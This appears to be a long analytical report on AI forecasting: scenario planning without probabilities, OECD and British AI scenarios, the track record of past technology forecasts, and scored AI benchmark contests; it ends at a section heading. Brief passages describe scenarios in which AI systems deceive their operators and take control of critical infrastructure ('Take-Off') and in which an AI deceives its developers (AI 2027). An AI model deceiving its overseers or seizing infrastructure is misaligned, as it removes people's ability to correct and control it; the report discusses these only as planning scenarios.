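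In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider asked the creators of the scenarios to supply probabilities. He argued that users would otherwise make up their own, less competently than the experts would. They might, for instance, assume that the scenarios were all equally likely, although nobody had chosen them on that basis.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, refused. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they replied that scientists can estimate the frequencies of natural processes they observe repeatedly, but that emissions depend on social and political choices people have not yet made. Any probabilities experts gave for those choices would be guesses, and expressing them as numbers would make them look like measurements.

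Schneider's fear about users came true with a later scenario, RCP8.5. Its creators meant it to represent the high end of possible emissions without climate policy. *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Hausfather and Peters, 2020) describes how researchers, journalists and policymakers came to treat it as the likely result of doing nothing new. The scenario leads to nearly 5 °C of warming by 2100 and generally requires coal use to grow fivefold. Hausfather and Peters thought existing policies pointed to about 3 °C, and urged scenario developers to give some indication of how likely their scenarios are.

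Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, found that RCP8.5 closely matched total emissions since 2005, and defended its use for planning up to the middle of the century. This is compatible with the criticism that RCP8.5 is a poor guide, which mostly concerns the later decades.

Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that precise probabilities would have been hard to defend, because in 2001 they would have depended on guesses about climate policy and the price of solar panels. But a label such as "high end, requires a fivefold increase in coal use" would have prevented much of the confusion.

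The British AI scenarios could be misread in the same way as RCP8.5. The Government Office for Science left any action by the British government out of the scenarios so that officials could test policies against them. "Take-Off", in which AI systems deceive their operators and control critical infrastructure, therefore describes a world where Britain did nothing in response, but someone could later mistakenly quote it as the government's expectation for 2030.

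### Whether scenario planning improves decisions

Most studies of scenario planning examine how it changes people's judgements, and few track how the resulting decisions turn out. The workshops at American transport agencies changed many judgements, but nobody knows yet whether the new judgements were better. The forecasting tournament measured accuracy only over months.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment in which scenario planning made management students less susceptible to the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. This finding is useful, but the students' decisions were part of a classroom exercise and can't be checked against later events.

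Advocates of scenario planning most often cite Shell's success in the 1970s. This is a single case, told mostly by people who worked on the scenarios, and we can't know how Shell would have handled the oil shock without scenarios. A good test would assign scenario planning at random to many organisations and compare their results ten or twenty years later. Few organisations would agree to that, and most would change their leaders and strategy several times in the meantime.

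So the case for the method rests mainly on reasoning. A team that has considered several futures will probably notice more weaknesses in its plan than a team that has considered one, but nobody has shown how often this leads to better results or whether it is worth the staff time. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government use its AI scenarios and regularly ask for them, which is evidence of demand but not of better policy.

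### Scenarios for AI in 2026

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published its own set of scenarios in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It illustrates these paths with earlier technologies. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster and faster after 2000.

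To make the paths concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extended METR's time horizons at a 50% success rate. If progress stalls, the horizon for software tasks doubles once more and stops at about four hours. If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. If it continues, the horizon doubles every seven months, and if it accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They admit that the 10% is fairly arbitrary, and calculate that the accelerated future would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, but in 2034 if it came 3% faster.

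Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four scenarios. They also interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, though all nine thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Readers who look only at the four headings will miss this useful information about likelihood.

Events soon contradicted part of one path. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. By February 2026, when their paper came out, METR's horizon had reached about 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science. That is three times the level at which the path assumed software skills would stall until 2030. METR's measure covers only one kind of work, and progress in robotics, for example, could still stall. But a planner who gave the four paths equal attention in March would have given a quarter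 of it to a future that was already wrong about software. Scenarios without probabilities can go out of date as quickly as forecasts, and this may be harder to notice because nobody scores them.

The OECD paper's scenarios contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to a note in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. A large group of scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the safety report. Bengio was also one of the nine experts, and Hobbs and colleagues thank members of the safety report's writing team for their input. The two publications should therefore not count as independent support for the same range of futures.

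Sarma and colleagues want planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as single figures to optimise around. They recommend sorting policies by how much each depends on timing. Expertise in testing AI systems is useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, whereas strict emergency safety rules make sense only if it arrives soon. Planners should base security measures on what AI can do in tests, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. They can provide help for workers as job losses appear, provided the means of delivering it already exist.

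They also suggest that agencies revisit any assumption of slow progress once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or once AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. But Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, yet none of these milestones alone led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

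This is sensible, but a trigger may pass unnoticed if nobody is obliged to act on it. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was already citing early signs that AI could soon handle software tasks lasting weeks. A middle course would be to name in advance an official who must hold a review within, say, 30 days of the trigger, but leave the review's outcome open.

GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the RAND study's text from outlines by human researchers, who checked and revised it. The researchers corrected invented references, outdated facts and overconfident summaries. Sarma and colleagues saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction, though they acknowledge that the models might share blind spots. They also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, although models from three AI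 companies drafted that recommendation. Readers should judge the study by its arguments and check its references, as they would with any review of other people's work.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan go further towards policies that do not depend on dates. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving fast, but expect its effects to be determined by how quickly people and organisations adapt. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Better security for hospitals' computers, for instance, would help against criminals using today's AI and against much stronger systems later.

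Resilience planning still has to account for timing, because a programme that takes five years to work does little good if the danger arrives in two. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready under the shortest credible timelines. A government that thinks those timelines likely should favour measures that work within months, even if they do less good in the long run.

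### Likelihoods and limited budgets

The main objection to planning without probabilities is that nobody with a limited budget can do it. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and would save £200 million in one particular future. On average, it saves more than it costs if that future has more than a 5% chance of happening. An official who decides whether to buy it is therefore acting as if the chance were above or below 5%, even if they never think of a number.

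When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted Britain's national AI scenarios, it took high AI capability for granted, keeping the three scenarios that assume it and dropping the two in which progress slows, according to the Government Office for Science. The department reasoned that its strategic question was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether advanced AI would exist. That assumption may well be right, but it is a judgement about likelihood. Even the Government Office for Science, which declined to estimate likelihoods, states in its key findings that AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" by 2030.

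Defenders of scenarios can argue that some dangers deserve a plan even at low odds. Sarma and colleagues give the examples of a war over Taiwan and an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. They also present the opposing case that money governments spend on remote dangers is not available for present ones, and that hasty regulation can protect large companies from smaller rivals. If a possible catastrophe is bad enough, the defenders' reasoning can justify almost any expense, unless someone sets a probability below which a danger is too unlikely to plan for.

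A better reply is that planners often need only a rough probability. The AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI before 2028, for example, is 35–65%. People at both ends would take a precaution that is worthwhile above 5%, but they might disagree about an emergency programme that is worthwhile only above 50%. So planners can take cheap, broadly useful steps while the experts argue, but who is right matters more for larger and more specialised commitments.

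In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) propose a way to combine scenarios with forecasts. They observe that every policy contains a prediction about its effects. In their method, planners first write contrasting scenarios, then identify near-term events that would be more likely in one than in another. Forecasters with good records estimate the probabilities of these events, and planners use the estimates to judge which scenario the world is moving towards.

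A small example shows how this could work. Suppose planners consider only a fast and a slow future for AI. They choose an event that would show within a year which one is under way, and judge that it has an 80% chance in the fast future and a 30% chance in the slow one. Forecasters, who need not have read the scenarios, put the chance of the event at 70%. If w is the probability of the fast future, then

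0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.7, so w = 0.8.

The forecasters' answer to a one-year question thus implies an 80% chance of the fast future. That figure rises to about 91% (0.8 × 0.8 / 0.7) if the event happens and falls to about 53% (0.8 × 0.2 / 0.3) if it does not.

The method has two weaknesses. First, the result is sensitive to the 80% and 30%, which come from the planners' own judgement. If the event's chance in the slow future were 50% rather than 30%, the same forecast would imply a 67% chance of the fast future instead of 80%. Second, the real future may match neither scenario. Using a cluster of events rather than one helps with both problems, since a surprising pattern of answers suggests that the scenarios need rewriting.

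Combining scenarios with forecasts still seems the most promising way to use scenarios for AI. The scenarios suggest questions that forecasters might not have thought to ask, and the forecasts give planners a reason to shift money from preparing for one future to preparing for another. This works better for AI than for most subjects because so many informative events take place within a year. The main risk is that progress may be so fast that governments have to make the largest decisions before the events that would have guided them.

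### Projections that change what they predict

People may respond to a projection about AI in ways that make it more or less likely to come true, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is about to fail and withdraw their money.

Moore's law is the standard example in technology of a forecast that helps bring itself about. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. The American semiconductor industry then used the trend as the baseline for its shared plans, so suppliers, chipmakers and investors all prepared for the same pace. Moore remarked in 1996 that such a trend "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knows it will fall behind if it does not keep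 pace. Sarma and colleagues, who quote the remark, see this as a useful form of coordination. But because thousands of engineers were working to keep the trend going, its long success is weak evidence that people can extrapolate other trends.

Forecasts of AI could also help bring about what they predict. Optimistic ones attract money and talent, which speed up development, and pessimistic ones may do the reverse. In *From Prediction to Foresight*, Pérez-Ortiz (2024) warns that even superforecasters' predictions could help fulfil themselves by swaying officials, markets or the public.

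The race in *AI 2027* is a more worrying case. In the story, Chinese agents steal OpenBrain's best model. In one of the two endings, the company and the American government press on because they fear losing their lead, despite evidence that their AI is deceiving them. An official in Washington who took this as a forecast of Chinese behaviour would have a reason to hurry, and so would an official in Beijing who took it as a forecast of American behaviour. Each would then see the other's haste as confirmation. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. The story was written as a warning, and nobody has shown that it made either government race harder.

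A prediction meant as a warning will turn out wrong if people act on it in time. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no slowdown. If the industry heeds the project's call to slow down, the predicted events will not happen by those dates, and critics may conclude that the danger was never real.

In principle, a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction. Suppose an event has an 80% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and each 10 points of published probability make people cautious enough to cut the real chance by 5 points. If the published probability is p, the real one is 0.8 − 0.5p. Publishing 80% would therefore lower the real chance to 40%. The only forecast that stays accurate after publication is about 53%, the solution to p = 0.8 − 0.5p. Herbert Simon (1954), in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, proved that such a figure exists as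 long as the public's response changes without sudden jumps.

Nobody can calculate this figure for AI, because nobody knows how governments and companies would respond. Publishing two conditional forecasts, one that assumes a deliberate slowdown and one that assumes none, is more practical. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for a related reason. Officials who are given only a 20% chance of an event cannot tell whether anything they do would change it, but they could estimate that effect from the gap between two conditional forecasts.

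## How past predictions of technology turned out

Researchers who have checked old technology forecasts report success rates from 14% to 76%. The forecasts differed in quality and the researchers graded them by very different rules, so no single rate can serve as a starting probability for AI. The studies are more useful for comparing one kind of forecast with another. For technologies with years of cost records, there is also a formula for how quickly forecast errors grow.

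### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each item independently from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the items had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The best-rated items included the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation.

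Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these opinions. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to happen. The wording is loose, but they also gave 25 "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%, which suggests that they thought the main list was likelier still. If they had given every item on the main list 90%, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

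*The Year 2000* denied trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. It presented a scenario but attached high confidence to the details, so its readers faced the same difficulty as readers of *AI 2027*.

### Larger samples

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, graded forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, the oldest from 1964. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, chose the documents and paid for the work. Mullins's team found 769 forecasts and could establish what had happened for 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Overall, 35% of forecasts succeeded, compared with 37% of those about technology and 18% of those about the economy.

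Mullins's team had earlier studied technology forecasts for the American defence department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the larger of those studies extracted 2,279 forecasts in 2012 and checked 1,055. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues reported in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) that shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones.

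*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher figure, an average accuracy score of 0.76. It assessed 81 predictions about military technology in 2020, taken from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army graded the predictions, giving partial credit to those that were partly right.

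| Study | Forecasts graded | Horizon | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 years | Average expert rating of 2 or better | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Up to 10 years | Event within 30% of the horizon, either side of the date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | (same set) | 11 years or more | Same rule | 14% |
| Mullins | 435, on technology and other subjects | 10 years or more | Same rule | 35% |
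| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | 20–30 years | A working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

The grading rules explain part of the gap between 14% and 76%. Kott and Perconti accepted any predicted technology that existed by 2020, however early it arrived. Under the 30% rule, a technology that arrives ten years early fails a 25-year forecast. The choice of documents matters too, because Mullins's team used the same rule in 2018 as in the earlier work and found more than twice the success rate for long forecasts. Within the 2018 sample, 68% of the forecasts in one NASA study succeeded, compared with 16% of those in a RAND study from 1964.

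The 30% rule allows a 30-year forecast to miss by nine years but a 10-year forecast by only three. So the similar success rates Mullins found for forecasts of 10 years, 11–20 years and more than 20 years do not mean that people dated distant events as precisely as near ones.

Mullins concluded that every forecasting method beat uninformed guessing, but the data do not support this for expert opinion. Forecasts from expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, while the team estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time. Their statistical test did not show that expert opinion was worse than guessing, and they treated this as evidence that it was better. Trend analysis, models and scenarios all beat 21% by more than luck would easily explain.

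### What the more accurate forecasts had in common

Forecasts about computing did best. In Albright's summary of the study, about 80% of forecasts in computers and communication succeeded, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar split, with averages of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Albright attributes computing's higher success rate to steady trends of rising capability and falling cost, which people could already see in 1967.

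However, a steady trend is easier to recognise afterwards. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that someone who had extended the historical pace of change in 1966 would have expected far more progress in materials, transport and medicine than occurred, and too little only in electronics. The successful predictions about computing were also largely that computers would become cheap and widespread. The RAND study of 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. That prediction is closer to what people now want to know about AI, and it turned out much less accurate.

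Forecasts that extended measured trends did better than those that relied on opinion. In Mullins's sample, quantitative trend analysis succeeded 49% of the time, models 38%, scenarios 31% and expert opinion 17%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, so it is unclear whether their low success rate reflects the method or just that study.

Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when, but in the later sample quantitative trends did better on both. Of the events predicted by experts, 19 of 58 could be shown to have happened, compared with 52 of 78 predicted from quantitative trends. Among the events that did happen, the experts missed the date by an average of ten years and the trend forecasts by about five.

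*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with later events and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated.

Precise wording makes a forecast easier to grade, but there is little sign that it makes the forecast more likely to be right. In Mullins's sample, a NASA study had the largest share of forecasts that needed a lot of interpretation, but its success rate was 41%, above the average.

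### Capability and adoption

Graders can reach opposite verdicts on the same forecast if one asks whether a technology exists and another asks whether people use it. Mullins's team counted a prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 as fulfilled because someone had built one, although a prediction that they would be commonplace by then was wrong. Similarly, Kay observed in 1998 that the automated grocery and department stores Kahn and Wiener had expected were technically feasible but unwanted.

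Kott and Perconti deliberately counted a system once it had passed its tests, even if no army had bought it, because armies often wait for a war before they buy. Grading capability this way is reasonable for someone who manages research. But a general who wants to know what weapons the other side will have in 2020 needs a forecast of adoption, and 0.76 would overstate the accuracy of that forecast. Similarly, people in Wise's sample predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technology itself.

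The distinction between capability and adoption makes a large difference to probabilities for AI. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will be able to handle most customer service calls by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance that, if it can, it will be doing so by then. The probability of adoption is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. Now suppose a forecaster writes only that "AI will take over customer service by 2028" and gives this 80%. If AI can handle the calls by then but isn't doing so, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 from a grader who tests the technology and 0.64 from one who counts the calls.

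Most of the AI milestones defined earlier concern capability. A company may prefer its coding AI to its engineers and still keep the engineers because of contracts, caution or loyalty. A correct forecast of an Automated Coder would then look wrong if judged by payroll figures.

### Vague claims and lenient graders

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* lists reasons old forecasts are hard to learn from. Many are too vague to grade, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few forecasters stated their confidence, which makes their calibration impossible to check. There is usually no record of what an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time, so nobody can tell how hard the questions were. And most forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy, because nobody planned to check their predictions.

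Even careful graders have to use their own judgment. In 1964, RAND forecasters predicted that soldiers would carry a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but soldiers had been using the bazooka since 1942. Mullins's team assumed that they must be misreading the forecast. Albright's eight experts differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had happened, and agreed least on ambiguous items such as new techniques for keeping fit.

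Forecasters who grade themselves tend to report better results. According to Hinesight, the blog of the futurist Andy Hines, the inventor Ray Kurzweil judged 78% of his own predictions to be exactly right and 3% to be wrong. Hines gives a score of about 67% for his own team, which published a book of forecasts for 2025 in 1997. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) reviewed that book with 16 years still to go, when a forecast that had not yet come true could still seem to be on track. The 78% and 67% are well above the 45% from Albright's panel, but they concern different predictions, so lenient grading may not be the only reason for the gap.

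Selection can also make the past look more predictable than it was. People remember Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 because newspapers praised them 50 years later, but Kott and Perconti knew of no systematic count of how many were right. Most studies also don't count the important technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this omission perhaps the most serious limitation of their work, since an unforeseen weapon can hurt an army as much as money spent on a weapon that never arrived.

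A similar flaw affects Mullins's finding that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. The team could measure timing errors only for the 236 of 423 forecasts whose events had a known date. The comparison therefore left out predictions of things that have never happened, which were the most over-optimistic of all.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collects 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common predictions were that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were made. The paper reports that experts contradicted one another considerably, and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

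The comparison between expert and non-expert predictions is still quoted, but it was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to how Armstrong and Sotala had built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and they agreed with the correction. The public dataset did not record who was an expert. The study therefore cannot settle whether experts were better at prediction. The predictions still disagree widely, so most of them must be wrong.

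Published predictions may also have been more optimistic than those of the field as a whole. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests two reasons: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Two polls support this. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists by the AI researcher Donald Michie. More than twice as many thought it would take 50 years or longer to reach adult human-level intelligence as thought it would take 20 years or less. At a 2006 conference, 41% of 123 participants thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

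Some famous AI researchers promised human-level AI within 20 years, but the field as a whole has not consistently done so. Anyone who cites those failed promises as a reason to distrust today's short timelines should also consider the sceptics of 2006, whose predictions now look doubtful because they may have put human-level AI too far in the future.

### How errors grow along a trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, avoided most of these grading problems by studying costs, which they could look up. They asked how wrong a forecaster would usually be in assuming that a technology's cost would keep falling at its past rate.

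Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost. In their model, it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the drift, which is negative when the cost falls, and n is the shock, with a standard deviation of K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. After a bad year, the cost continues from its new level rather than returning to its old trend line, so shocks accumulate.

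A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

In the second bracket, τ comes from future shocks and τ²/m comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so with only three years of data, a mistaken trend adds more error than all the future shocks together once the forecast goes beyond three years. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate K, and is close to 1 when there are many years of data.

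Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They pretended to be at various dates in the past, used only the last five yearly changes, and made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large. One reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs. The researchers therefore linked each year's shock to the previous one with a parameter θ (theta), and found that θ = 0.63 fitted the errors well. The variance of the forecast then becomes K² × A/(1 + θ²), where

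A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

Their example is solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. A forecast for four years later works out as follows:

- The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−0.4) = $0.55.
- The time term is 4 + 16/33 = 4.48, so A = −1.26 + 2.62 × 4.48 = 10.48.
- The standard deviation is 0.15 × √(10.48/1.40) = 0.41.
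- The 95% interval runs from 0.55 × e^(−1.96 × 0.41) to 0.55 × e^(1.96 × 0.41), or from $0.25 to $1.23.

The same calculation for other horizons gives:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% interval | Chance that the cost is no lower than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 | 26% |
| 4 | $0.55 | $0.25 to $1.23 | 17% |
| 17 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 5% |

The further ahead forecasters look, the less sure they are of the price but the more sure they are that it will have fallen, because the downward trend gradually outweighs the random shocks. This may be one reason people can be right about where a technology is heading but badly wrong about when it will get there.

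The model also helps explain why computing has been easier to predict. For solar panels, a standard deviation of 0.41 after four years equals about four years of average progress, so a forecast that the price will reach a certain level in four years could easily be several years out. Transistor costs had larger shocks, with a K of 0.24, but they fell five times as fast, so the same calculation gives an error of about 1.3 years of progress.

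Adding production data does not necessarily improve a forecast of a technology's cost. Forecasters can extend the cost trend over time, or they can use an experience curve, which assumes that cost falls as total production rises. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

These results probably make trend forecasting look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave nuclear power out. Experts also did badly on nuclear power, underestimating its cost in the United States by a factor of about three for decades.

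AI adds a further difficulty because the formula applies to quantities that have been measured consistently. Even a perfect forecast of a test score or a cost would not tell us when an Automated Coder will arrive unless we also knew what score or cost that milestone requires.

### From decades to four years

Most of these forecasts looked 10 to 30 years ahead, while the projections for 2027 to 2030 now look one to four years ahead. The closest comparison is with forecasts of up to ten years, 38–39% of which succeeded under the 30% rule. For an event forecast two years ahead, that rule allows an error of about seven months either way. A reader who knows nothing else about a published two-year forecast can reasonably start with a probability near 40% that it will come true within that margin.

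That figure needs adjusting for this case. It comes from forecasts about many technologies, and those about computing and robotics were more accurate than the rest. But many of the successful forecasts were probably about modest extensions of existing products, whereas an AI that replaces a company's researchers would be new. The figure also doesn't show whether the event will happen by some later date, which is often what matters for policy.

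A shorter horizon leaves less time for surprises, but it may improve accuracy less than people expect. In Tetlock's studies of political forecasts, experts were less accurate over three to five years than over one or two. Open Philanthropy's review notes that the difference was smaller than its author had assumed from the common claim that accuracy falls towards chance after five years.

Four years of AI development may now include as many new products and research results as a decade or more did in the fields that Albright and Mullins studied, so a four-year forecast about AI may be less short-term than it seems. The old record also does not show which way today's forecasters will err. Kahn and Wiener expected too much in most fields, while the forecasters in Todd's recent comparison expected too little from AI. Past failures are therefore a better reason to widen the range of dates than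 to move all of them later.

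## Contests in which forecasts of AI progress have been scored

Few of the old technology forecasts came with a probability or a clear rule for settling them. Since 2021, researchers have run several contests on AI progress in which the forecasts have both. AI has usually scored higher on tests of skill than the contestants expected, sometimes by a wide margin. Their forecasts on other questions, such as the supply of computing power, the number of research papers and public concern about AI, were more often too high.

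### Four benchmarks, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI would reach on four benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

The best score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. That nearly matched their forecast for 2025, 52%, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. AI also did slightly better than they expected at recognising what happens in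 videos (75.3% against 73.0%). It did worse than expected only on images altered to fool it (66.6% against 70.4%).

The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google published the record score, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

The contest's design also partly excuses the forecasters' errors. Prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. They gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of passing 50.3% by then, and AI reached that score four years early.

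Forecasters who had adjusted to the surprise did better the following year. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, were near the middle of his ranges, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better, while Hypermind's contestants were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had also listed in advance the ways MATH scores might improve, such as better prompts and larger models. He had expected only some of these improvements, but most of them happened.

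### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been settled so far. Four of the 38 concerned AI benchmarks and contests, and the table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what happened.

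| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four events had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended on the rapid improvement of language models. If they were so closely linked that the least likely event guaranteed the other three, the implied chance would be 2.3%. The forecasts in the table are therefore closer to one serious error than to four.

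Some of the experts' advantage may have come from more recent news rather than better judgement. In the tournament's first round, superforecasters gave a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Minerva had just reached 50%, and the experts may have heard about it sooner. The superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably in the later round.

Across all the tournament's settled questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected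 faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Two fields are too few to tell whether the AI experts understood their subject better or whether specialists are generally hopeful about their own field and happened to be right about AI.

Individual contestants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which suits such rules. Assuming no change would have given a very inaccurate forecast for the MATH benchmark. It is hard to recognise which questions concern something that is about to change quickly, and the contestants as a group were not good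 enough at this to gain an advantage.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing one group over another did. But there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

Accuracy on the settled questions also had almost no correlation with people's views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. This is disappointing because the organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the two sides discussed their arguments for four months, with incentives to share their best ones, but neither changed the other's views much. More of the questions will be settled in 2030.

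### The AI Digest survey of 2025

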